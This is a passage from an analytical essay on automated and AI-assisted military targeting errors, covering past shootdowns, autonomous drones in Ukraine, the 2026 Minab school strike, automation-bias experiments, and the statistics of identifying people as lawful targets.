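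The Defense Science Board blamed the IFF equipment, poor communication between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation, which was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft. Training had taught the operators to trust the software. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their aircraft-tracking skills had faded.

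The board recommended giving operators more control. That might have saved the Tornado, but the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control and still shot down an airliner. John Hawley, who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, warns in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017) that the tasks automation leaves to people can be hard to prepare for and perform.

### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but had not closed its airspace. The first missile reached the airliner less than three minutes after take-off.

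Iran's civil aviation authority, in its final report of March 2021, traced the mistake to the unit's radar. The crew had moved the launcher without realigning it with north, so every direction the radar displayed was off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator took it for a hostile target, tried to reach his command centre, got no answer and fired without the required permission.

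A Revolutionary Guards commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. But the unit fired a second missile about half a minute after the first, so it had at least some time to reconsider. A Canadian forensic team, reporting in June 2021, found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but complained that Iran had not substantiated its explanation. The account of the misaligned radar therefore depends largely on Iran's own statements.

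| | Time to decide | What the system showed | What the crew believed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes for the captain, under 1 at the end | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, plus one stray military code | A diving F-14 | The crew's reading |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile | The same | The software's classification |
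| PS752, 2020 | 10 seconds, according to Hajizadeh | An aircraft in the wrong direction | A cruise missile | The radar's alignment and the crew's reading |

The crew of the Vincennes would have corrected their mistake if they had checked the altitude again. The Patriot crew needed a working link to another radar, because they would have learned nothing more by watching their symbol for the whole minute. The Iranian operator needed either a correctly aligned radar or someone at the airport who could tell him what had just taken off.

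### Friendly fire in the Iran war

The best-documented friendly-fire case of the 2026 war with Iran involved a human pilot. On 2 March, three American F-15E jets crashed in Kuwait during an Iranian missile and drone attack. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that investigators preliminarily suspect one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot of firing three missiles at the three jets.

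*Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (Antena 3, 2026) cites the Journal's sources as saying that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has since listed all three as friendly-fire losses. None of these accounts explains what the pilot's instruments showed or how long he had, so the case cannot yet be added to the table. It does show that a person can repeat the same wrong identification three times, much as a program would.

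### Drones that finish the attack alone

A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. Jamming tends to be worst near the target because forces place jammers around what they most want to protect. As a result, the pilot often loses control in the last few hundred metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

Image recognition can take over at this point. Engineers train the software on many labelled pictures, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. In flight, it marks shapes in the video that resemble things it has learned, such as trucks or tanks. The pilot confirms one of them as the target, and the software finds the same shape in each new frame and keeps steering the drone towards it even if the link fails.

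The most widely cited hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who put drones' success rate at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. A force that once needed eight or nine drones per target could often manage with one or two.

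These are estimates by people who use or sell the technology, and nobody ran a trial in which similar drones flew at similar targets with and without it. The software may only double the success rate of highly skilled pilots, who reportedly succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it. A "hit" can also mean striking within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, which may disable a tank without destroying it. Still, the reported gain is so large that the software probably raises the hit rate even if the estimates are considerably exaggerated.

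A hit rate does not show whether the target was lawful. Suppose pilots misidentify one target in ten and launch 100 drones. At a 15 per cent hit rate, 15 drones hit their targets, and on average 1.5 of those targets are the wrong ones. At 75 per cent, 75 drones hit and the average rises to 7.5 wrong targets, because better guidance makes a drone more likely to hit whatever the pilot chose, whether that is a rocket team or a farmer mistaken for one. If the force stops after 15 hits, it still hits 1.5 wrong targets on average, but uses about 20 drones instead of 100.

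Locking on early also brings back the problem of delay, because the scene can change before the drone arrives. CSIS reports that drones in combat recognise targets from about a kilometre away on average. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover that distance. In that time, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour could travel 500 metres and stop beside people queuing at a bakery. A pilot with a working link could still steer the drone away, but without that link nobody can carry out the duty to cancel the attack.

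There is also a humanitarian argument for such software. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times investigation (Kramer, 2026), reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb falls without any check on what is underneath it. This is a fair point about shells, but it is less persuasive if the drone replaces a pilot who could see the queue and turn away.

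### What recognition software gets wrong

Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and dummy artillery as decoys. A good decoy has the outline that the software learned to look for, so software that gets better at recognising tanks can also become more likely to mistake a decoy for a real one. CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists decoys among the main things that confuse it. Both can be true because each side keeps changing its tricks, and engineers must keep retraining the software on new images.

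Fog, rain, snow and darkness remove detail from the image, so the software may miss the target or, after locking on, drift to something similar nearby. Cities add clutter and partly hidden objects. In an unfamiliar scene, a program with only a few categories may put a new object in whichever fits best, as the observer in the earlier example did with a truck full of irrigation pipes.

Even perfect recognition of shapes would not settle most of the legal question of whether a target may be attacked. CSIS describes a Ukrainian product that can identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. A tank is almost always a military objective, but a minivan might carry soldiers or a family.

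Few people have published figures for accuracy in war. In 2024 Bloomberg reported a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for the image recognition in Maven, the American targeting platform. In snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. The figures date from early 2024, and image recognition has advanced since then. They also cover only how many real tanks were identified, and omit false alarms, such as tractors the software mistook for tanks.

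According to CSIS, Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and cruise missiles, reportedly has a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent. This could mean that 1.6 per cent of its alerts are false, which would be excellent. It could also mean that 1.6 per cent of harmless noises trigger an alert. In that case, if there were 1,000 harmless noises for every drone, Zvook would raise about 16 false alerts for each real one. Either rate might be tolerable for Zvook, because an alert typically leads someone to switch on a radar, but a weapon with the same error rate would respond to a false alert by attacking.

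### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In 2025 CSIS found that fully autonomous weapons had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may be evidence that this has changed. According to Kramer, the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the men as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

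Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. They reported finding small computers made by the American company Nvidia, but no antennas for a pilot to steer by. The computer's contents were unencrypted. According to the officials, it held pictures of the terrain, which let the drone navigate by landmarks, and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

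Some parts of this account are better supported than others.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia carried Nvidia computers | Reporters photographed the computer inside two other drones, which had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
| The drone that killed three people carried one | Ukrainian officials |
| No pilot steered it at the end | The missing antennas, and the officials' reading of the computer |
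| Its software could pick out propane tanks | The officials' reading of the code |
| It was heading for propane tanks when it crashed | Inference from the code and the flight |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone without one could be flying a pre-programmed route to fixed coordinates. The code is the important evidence, but no independent expert appears to have published an analysis of it. Bondar called the Nvidia computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, and said this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

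If the officials are right, people chose the city, the station and the kind of object to attack, and the software chose the particular object once the drone arrived. That makes the drone an autonomous weapon, although its software had very little left to choose. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says the deaths are thought to be the first Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. That description is accurate for the last few seconds, but it could make readers forget that people picked the station.

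The strike is weak evidence about whether machines can tell civilian objects from military ones. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and nothing in these accounts suggests that this one served the army. Even software that recognised its propane tanks perfectly would only have carried out the operators' choice to attack it. The deaths also seem to have resulted from a navigation failure, since the drone hit a wall on the way. The case does show that an armed force may test such a weapon in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had also been sending such drones at military recruitment centres. Kramer adds that it is not clear why Russia chose these targets for its tests.

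### Where fast automatic engagement has worked

Automatic weapons have the best record against targets like the nine ballistic missiles of 2003. Few civilians were in the way, the missiles behaved like almost nothing else in the sky, and each engagement was short and covered a limited area. Weapons such as the Phalanx gun work under similar conditions.

The Vincennes had few of these advantages. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its waters, and Oman's control centre handled at least 1,775 airline flights in one week that July. The ship was also so close to Bandar Abbas that its long-range radar could give it little extra time. PS752 had just taken off from an international airport.

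Commanders can create some of the right conditions. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, to keep them away from areas where a battery might fire. Limiting the hours when batteries are free to fire also helps. The 41,000 sorties of 2003 averaged 57 an hour. If Patriot batteries had been free to fire only during ten hours around the missile attacks, they would have met about 570 sorties, and at the same error rate the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down would have fallen from 2 to about 0.03. This assumes that the sky was no busier than usual during those hours. The restriction would also have left the batteries undefended against anti-radiation missiles for the rest of the month.

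How distinctive a target is depends partly on how programmers define it. A definition that covered anything flying like any anti-radiation missile in the world also matched a Tornado coming in to land. A definition based on Iraq's own weapons might have excluded the Tornado, but a weapon with a narrow definition may ignore a missile nobody knew the enemy had.

For drones attacking targets on the ground, the nearest equivalent is a search for tanks along a stretch of front that civilians have left. Limits on time and area are not enough to protect civilians when the target looks like them or their vehicles. A drone looking for minivans would still endanger civilians if it searched only one street for one minute.

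## Do human reviewers catch errors when targets come quickly?

Human reviewers can catch a targeting error if they have evidence against it, time to examine that evidence, and some reason to doubt the target file. Speed takes away the time, but reviewers can lack the evidence or a reason for doubt even when they aren't rushed. Reviewers seem to have been short of all three before the American strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

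### How a school stayed on the target list

Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's articles as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

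The Pentagon had not published the inquiry's report by 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Anyone can check satellite images of the site, but the account of what happened inside the headquarters depends on those officials, who may have reasons to stress some failures over others.

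The school, Shajarah Tayyebeh, stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the database the US uses to develop its targets, so the notes never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, and nobody updated its entry.

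MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Keeping such records current takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence services needed more than a year to update the critical information on targets there. MIDB also holds the American no-strike lists, so a school wrongly entered as a naval facility may also be missing from those lists.

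Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Staff entered the Minab site, a school still listed under its old label, into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The school became a recommended target for the first day.

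Some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the government's data or any gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Both may be right, since Maven could have done everything its makers promised while its users relied on a check it did not perform.

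The New Indian Express reports that intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the recommendation, and that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. The specialists in civilian harm never saw the site. Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut their numbers across the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one person on Central Command's team of ten, and planners had decided not to involve the group. Its reviews had been routine in recent years but were not compulsory, and one might not have exposed the mistake. A reviewer who mapped the surroundings from recent images would probably have seen a school, but one who looked the site up in MIDB would have found it listed as a naval facility.

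Under American doctrine, commanders can also use "target vetting", which re-examines the intelligence behind a target, including new images and disagreements between analysts. Central Command vetted targets before the war, so either it didn't vet the school or the vetting failed to catch the error. The New York Times has reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared, and someone who studied the images closely might have noticed them.

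### The death toll and the official response

Counts of the dead range from 156 to nearly 200. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives 168, but also includes the local prosecutor's later count of 156, 120 of them pupils. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran cites the prosecutor's figures, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. ABC Color lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, which also adds up to 156.

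American news organisations give less consistent death tolls. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives a figure of at least 156, citing Drop Site News, whose journalists interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead, including about 120 children. In September, it reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A total of about 156 has the most support, although several of these counts may come from the same prosecutor.

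The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at one point blamed Iran, and in July doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. But Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the damage to an American strike in testimony to the House of Representatives in May. A preliminary Pentagon review had reached the same conclusion. No published account contradicts Cooper's statement that a human always made the final decision. Maven served as a decision-support system, and people approved the strike on the school.

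In September the UN mission found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times reports that the mission also saw reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The finding is not binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

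The duty to verify targets covers only what is feasible. The US can easily get a recent photograph of one building, but it is harder to get recent photographs of 1,000 buildings in a few days and have an analyst study each one. But the US chose the date and size of the assault, whereas a Patriot crew cannot choose when missiles come towards it or how many.

### Did haste cause the mistake?

The officials describe haste as one of several causes, and the history of the file supports them. The building passed several reviews between 2019 and the war, when there was no urgent deadline, so more time for the same kind of review would probably not have changed the result. Haste mattered because it removed some of the last chances for someone to notice the error by accident. A person who spends hours assembling a list may open an image and wonder why a naval base has a football pitch. The 86-second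 average for the first day does not show how long anyone looked at this target.

An American strike in Kabul shows that people can make a similar mistake without software that recommends a target. On 29 August 2021 a drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport. The military was expecting another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts found one and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, but they took him for a member of Islamic State and thought the water containers he was loading were explosives.

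Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought a viewer would have had to be looking for a child to notice.

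The analysts in Kabul misread fresh evidence, whereas the staff who approved the Minab strike relied on a record that was years out of date. In both cases, an early label shaped how people interpreted everything that came afterwards. Maven should therefore be compared with real staff, who make mistakes. Its critics have a stronger argument about scale. Eight hours of mistaken surveillance led to one strike in Kabul, but software that assembles a target list in minutes can pass on every old error in a database in a single night.

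### Why five reviewers can miss what one photograph shows

Armed forces often respond to worries about AI by pointing to the number of people who must approve a strike. How much each additional person helps to catch errors depends on whether they see different evidence from the others.

Suppose 100 proposed targets are wrong. In 90 cases the mistake is visible in the file, such as coordinates that do not match the address. In the other 10 the file is consistent but out of date. Five reviewers read each file, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a visible mistake. The chance that all five miss one is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so they will almost certainly catch all 90. They will catch none of the other 10, and adding reviewers would not help, because nothing in the file shows the mistake. One person with recent photographs and the same 80 per cent success rate would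 catch about 8 of them.

Even for visible mistakes, 1 in 3,000 is optimistic. A lawyer who knows that an imagery specialist has approved a target has less reason to examine the picture, and the specialist may be less careful if they expect a lawyer to look too. Staff who expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence had a similar reason to check less carefully.

### What experiments show about automation bias

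Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the software gave no warning (an error of omission). If the officials' account is right, the Minab strike involved both, because staff accepted a recommendation and took the lack of a warning as reassurance. Experimenters have mostly studied errors of commission.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest military-themed experiment, which they ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft, with parts of the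 picture hidden.

After each answer, most participants received a second opinion, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with very little experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

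In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

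Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. In some of those rounds, participants had already chosen the wrong answer, so the advice only confirmed it. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for the public), wrong advice overturned about one in nine correct answers among the cadets and one in three among the public.

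The cadets did much better than the public, though it is hard to know why. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI as reasons. The cadets also took part three years later, after chatbots had become common, and were better at recognising aircraft. The public's score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but not for every difference between West Point cadets and students in other countries.

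Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. Anyone who kept their first answer counted as rejecting the advice, and the analysis seems to include people whose first answer the AI had confirmed, so many of those counted may have agreed with the advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, which is close to the total of about 524 rounds with AI advice that one would expect from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

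The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. They switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. The adviser described this way was no more accurate than the untested one, so the cadets were responding to an uninformative claim, although Kahn and colleagues see the response as well-calibrated trust. An officer could likewise trust a system too much because of claims in a manufacturer's brochure.

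### Advice about whether to kill

People deferred far more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Each participant saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds apiece, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

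In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases where a robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants reversed their identification in 67 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65 per cent of disagreements even when the machine gave its answers in a text box, much as a targeting program might.

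Deferring to the robot could be reasonable, because the symbol had gone and participants had nothing to check their memory against. If a person is right 72 per cent of the time and an independent adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, the person has only a 39 per cent chance of being right when the two disagree, so changing the answer is sensible. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, without having seen any evidence that it was ever right. To judge when to defer, a targeting reviewer would need to know how often the software is wrong about that type of target.

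Other work suggests that advice can easily lead people to beliefs they would not otherwise hold. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Almost nobody in one group chose person C, but 35 per cent did in the group that learned that an AI had chosen C, and they said they trusted the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI continued to make its errors after the experimenters took it away. If the same happens in a headquarters, switching off a faulty system would not immediately restore its users' independent judgement.

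### How close are these experiments to real targeting?

| | Kahn and colleagues | Holbrook and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 cadets and 702 young members of the public | 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online |
| Task | Recognise an aircraft from a guide | Remember a symbol after it has gone |
| Could participants check the advice? | Yes, in the easier rounds | No |
| How often was the advice wrong? | About half the time | About half the time |
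| Effect | Cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 8 per cent of rounds that had it, the public in about 18 per cent | Participants reversed 58 to 67 per cent of answers when the robot disagreed |

Kahn and colleagues' task is closer to real targeting work, because participants compared a picture with known features, as an imagery analyst does. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, and that they designed it to make people feel the gravity of the decision. Neither experiment let participants ask for another photograph or consult a lawyer. Kahn and colleagues allowed 7 or 10 seconds, which is shorter than the 20-second reviews that journalists have reported from Gaza.

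Real staff might defer less than these participants because they have training, colleagues and legal responsibility, but they might also defer more, for two reasons. First, participants in both experiments had to commit to an answer before they received advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list from Maven sees the recommendation first. Second, the advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time. A useful targeting system would be wrong much less often, so its reviewers would have less reason to expect an error such as a school on the list. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

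There is still almost no evidence about how serving personnel behave. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were cadets who had not yet become officers. Earlier surveys of cadets and soldiers asked about their attitudes to AI. Testing an experienced targeting team would mean giving it realistic files, some of them wrong, and counting which ones it approved.

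Neither study could have captured the most worrying behaviour at Minab, because every piece of advice was an explicit answer. An experiment on errors of omission would give participants a plausible but outdated file, without any advice from the software, and record whether anyone asked how old the photograph was.

### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

A defender of AI could reply that the lesson of Minab is to also use software to check targets. Satellite images had shown evidence for years that the building was a school. No person had time to compare 1,000 entries with recent images, but a program might have done it overnight.

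Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that, according to a person familiar with the work, re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. The Pentagon announced a similar project in June 2026. The War on the Rocks commentary discussed earlier goes further, proposing that an AI argue against every recommendation.

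An automated checker could address the weakness in the five-reviewer example if it uses evidence from outside the file. A program that searched only MIDB for contradictions would have found none at Minab, because MIDB was consistently wrong. The analyst's 2019 remarks, a commercial satellite image or a public map could each have revealed a contradiction. Much of the benefit might come from connecting the databases, which does not require AI.

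An opponent can also exploit a public map by labelling a barracks as a school, so a flag should lead to closer inspection and not automatically remove a target. A credible flag would also create the doubt that triggers Article 52's presumption of civilian use.

The harder problem is how reviewers will behave once they have a checker. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 are wrong. Reviewers working alone catch 12 and miss 8. A checker then flags 16 of the 20 wrong targets and 49 of the 980 valid ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. In this example, a reviewer who investigates a flag always reaches the right answer.

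| What reviewers do | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| Work without the checker | 8 |
| Investigate every flag and review the other targets as carefully as before | 1.6 |
| Investigate every flag and approve everything else | 4 |
| Ignore half of the flags and approve everything else | 12 |

So the same software can cut the number of errors by four-fifths or increase it by half. Reviewers have an incentive to approve every unflagged target, because it saves time. Checking only the 65 flagged targets, at half an hour each, would take about 33 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. Reviewers might also start to ignore flags, since most of those they investigate turn out to be false alarms. Staff at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven to raise alarms before it could, and they will have more reason to trust it now.

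Holbrook and colleagues mention two possible remedies: making people think for a set time before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only if they ask. In another team's experiment on planning healthy meals, measures like these reduced overreliance. But Holbrook and colleagues' own participants answered before hearing from the robot, and most still abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed. Answering first probably helps more if reviewers have to write down their evidence, such as the date of the latest image and what it shows. They can then check the machine's answer against that evidence instead of relying only on how confident they feel.

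### What would show that a checker works?

According to one unnamed person, Palantir's changes have "already caught some anomalies". The claim came without figures for how many targets the software examined, how many errors it missed or how many of its alarms were false. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the software does better than flagging targets at random.

A convincing test would plant known errors among realistic files without telling reviewers which files contained them. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' luggage. The planted errors should include out-of-date labels, mistaken identities like the one in Kabul, and duplicated reports that appear to confirm each other. The test would have to run at the pace of a real opening assault, with the usual number of staff, and nobody could be allowed to attack a planted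 target.

The number of planted errors also matters. If a team with a checker catches all 10 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, the testers would need to plant about 60 errors and the team would have to catch them all.

Testers should compare three groups: reviewers alone, reviewers with the checker, and reviewers with fresh photographs and extra time but no checker. If the third group does as well as the second, the improvement came from the new evidence, and an armed force could get it by taking more photographs and planning fewer strikes. Testers should also count separately the errors that the checker did not flag. If reviewers with the checker catch fewer of these than reviewers without it, they have begun to assume that a target is correct when the checker doesn't flag it.

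Developers could also run the checker on old cases, using only information available before each strike. Minab is now a poor test, because everyone who builds such a system knows to look for a school beside a naval base. Strikes the developers have never heard of would be better tests, but an outside body would have to select them from military records. The selection should include correct strikes as well as mistaken ones, since software that flagged every strike would catch every mistake.

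Reviewers who did well in tests could catch fewer errors later, as they grew used to the system and opponents learned to deceive it. The armed force would therefore have to keep planting errors during operations and investigate a random sample of all its strikes afterwards. If it investigated only the strikes that journalists had exposed, it would overlook errors that the software, the reviewers and the press had all missed.

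## Can a system judge who a particular person is?

A person is harder to classify than a building or a tank, because whether an enemy may lawfully attack him depends on facts that a camera often cannot show and that can change within seconds. A photograph of the school in Minab would have shown a football pitch, but no photograph shows that a man has joined an armed group or has since left it.

Nathan Wood (2025) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that when regular armies target each other's equipment, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is mostly a matter of recognising objects. A tank's status as a target does not depend on what its driver has done before. Software still makes mistakes in recognising objects. Some anti-tank weapons detect vehicles by their sound or by vibrations in the ground, and may mistake a bulldozer for a tank.

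### What makes a person a lawful target

In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets even while they sleep, because they belong to the armed forces. Uniforms make this membership visible, though army medics and chaplains also wear uniforms and the law protects them.

Armed groups without uniforms cause more difficulty. The ICRC holds that an enemy may attack a member of such a group at any time only if his continuing function is to fight, so the group's accountant remains a civilian. The United States holds that belonging to the group can be enough. Civilians outside any group lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Wood's examples of acts that can count as direct participation include keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by phone and carrying supplies to fighting units. From the air, someone directing mortar fire by phone looks much like someone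 making an ordinary call.

Suppose a drone films four men standing beside the rocket team's truck. The video shows four adults in ordinary clothes, but their legal positions differ.

| Who he is | May the enemy attack him? |
|---|---|
| A member of the rocket team | Yes |
| A farmer whom the team has paid to deliver rockets to the launch site | Probably during the delivery, but not once he has gone home |
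| The team's medic | No |
| A second member of the team, who has just put his hands up | No, from the moment he clearly surrenders |

Software might help with three separate tasks: matching a man with a known individual, inferring from his past behaviour that he belongs to the group, and recognising what he is doing now. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

### Finding a known individual

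A face-matching program can be good at confirming an identification even if it is poor at searching a crowd. Suppose a program recognises a wanted man 90 per cent of the time and wrongly matches 1 stranger in 1,000. If it scans 50,000 people passing through a checkpoint, it will match about 50 strangers and at most one wanted man, so about 98 per cent of its matches will be wrong. But if intelligence officers already have good reason to think there is a 50 per cent chance that a man leaving a certain house is the one they want, a match raises that probability to about 99.9 per cent.

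Armed forces also track people through their phones, but a phone's location shows only where the phone is. Its owner may have lent it to his brother or left it at home. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza, including the location-alert system "Where's Daddy?", relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

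Even a perfect match shows only that this is the man on the list. A person or a program must already have put the right man on it.

### Why a system that is 90 per cent accurate can be mostly wrong

Software infers membership by looking for people who behave like known or suspected members. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that can propose someone as a target because his pattern of life, such as where he goes and when, resembles that of other suspects. But a fighter's cousin, doctor or taxi driver may have a similar pattern.

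Suppose 2 per cent of a population are fighters, and a system correctly marks 90 per cent of them but also wrongly marks 10 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it marks 180 of the 200 fighters and 980 of the 9,800 others. Only about 16 per cent of the 1,160 people it marks are fighters.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of fighters whom the system marks and *f* the share of other people whom it marks,

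precision = (*b* × *s*) ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

| Share of non-fighters correctly left unmarked | Fighters marked | Others marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 99% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 99.9% | 180 | 10 | 95% |

Finding more of the fighters would barely improve precision. If the system in the top row found all 200, its precision would rise only to 17 per cent, because it would still wrongly mark 980 other people. To reach 99 per cent precision while finding 90 per cent of the fighters, it could wrongly mark no more than about 1 in 5,400 of the other people.

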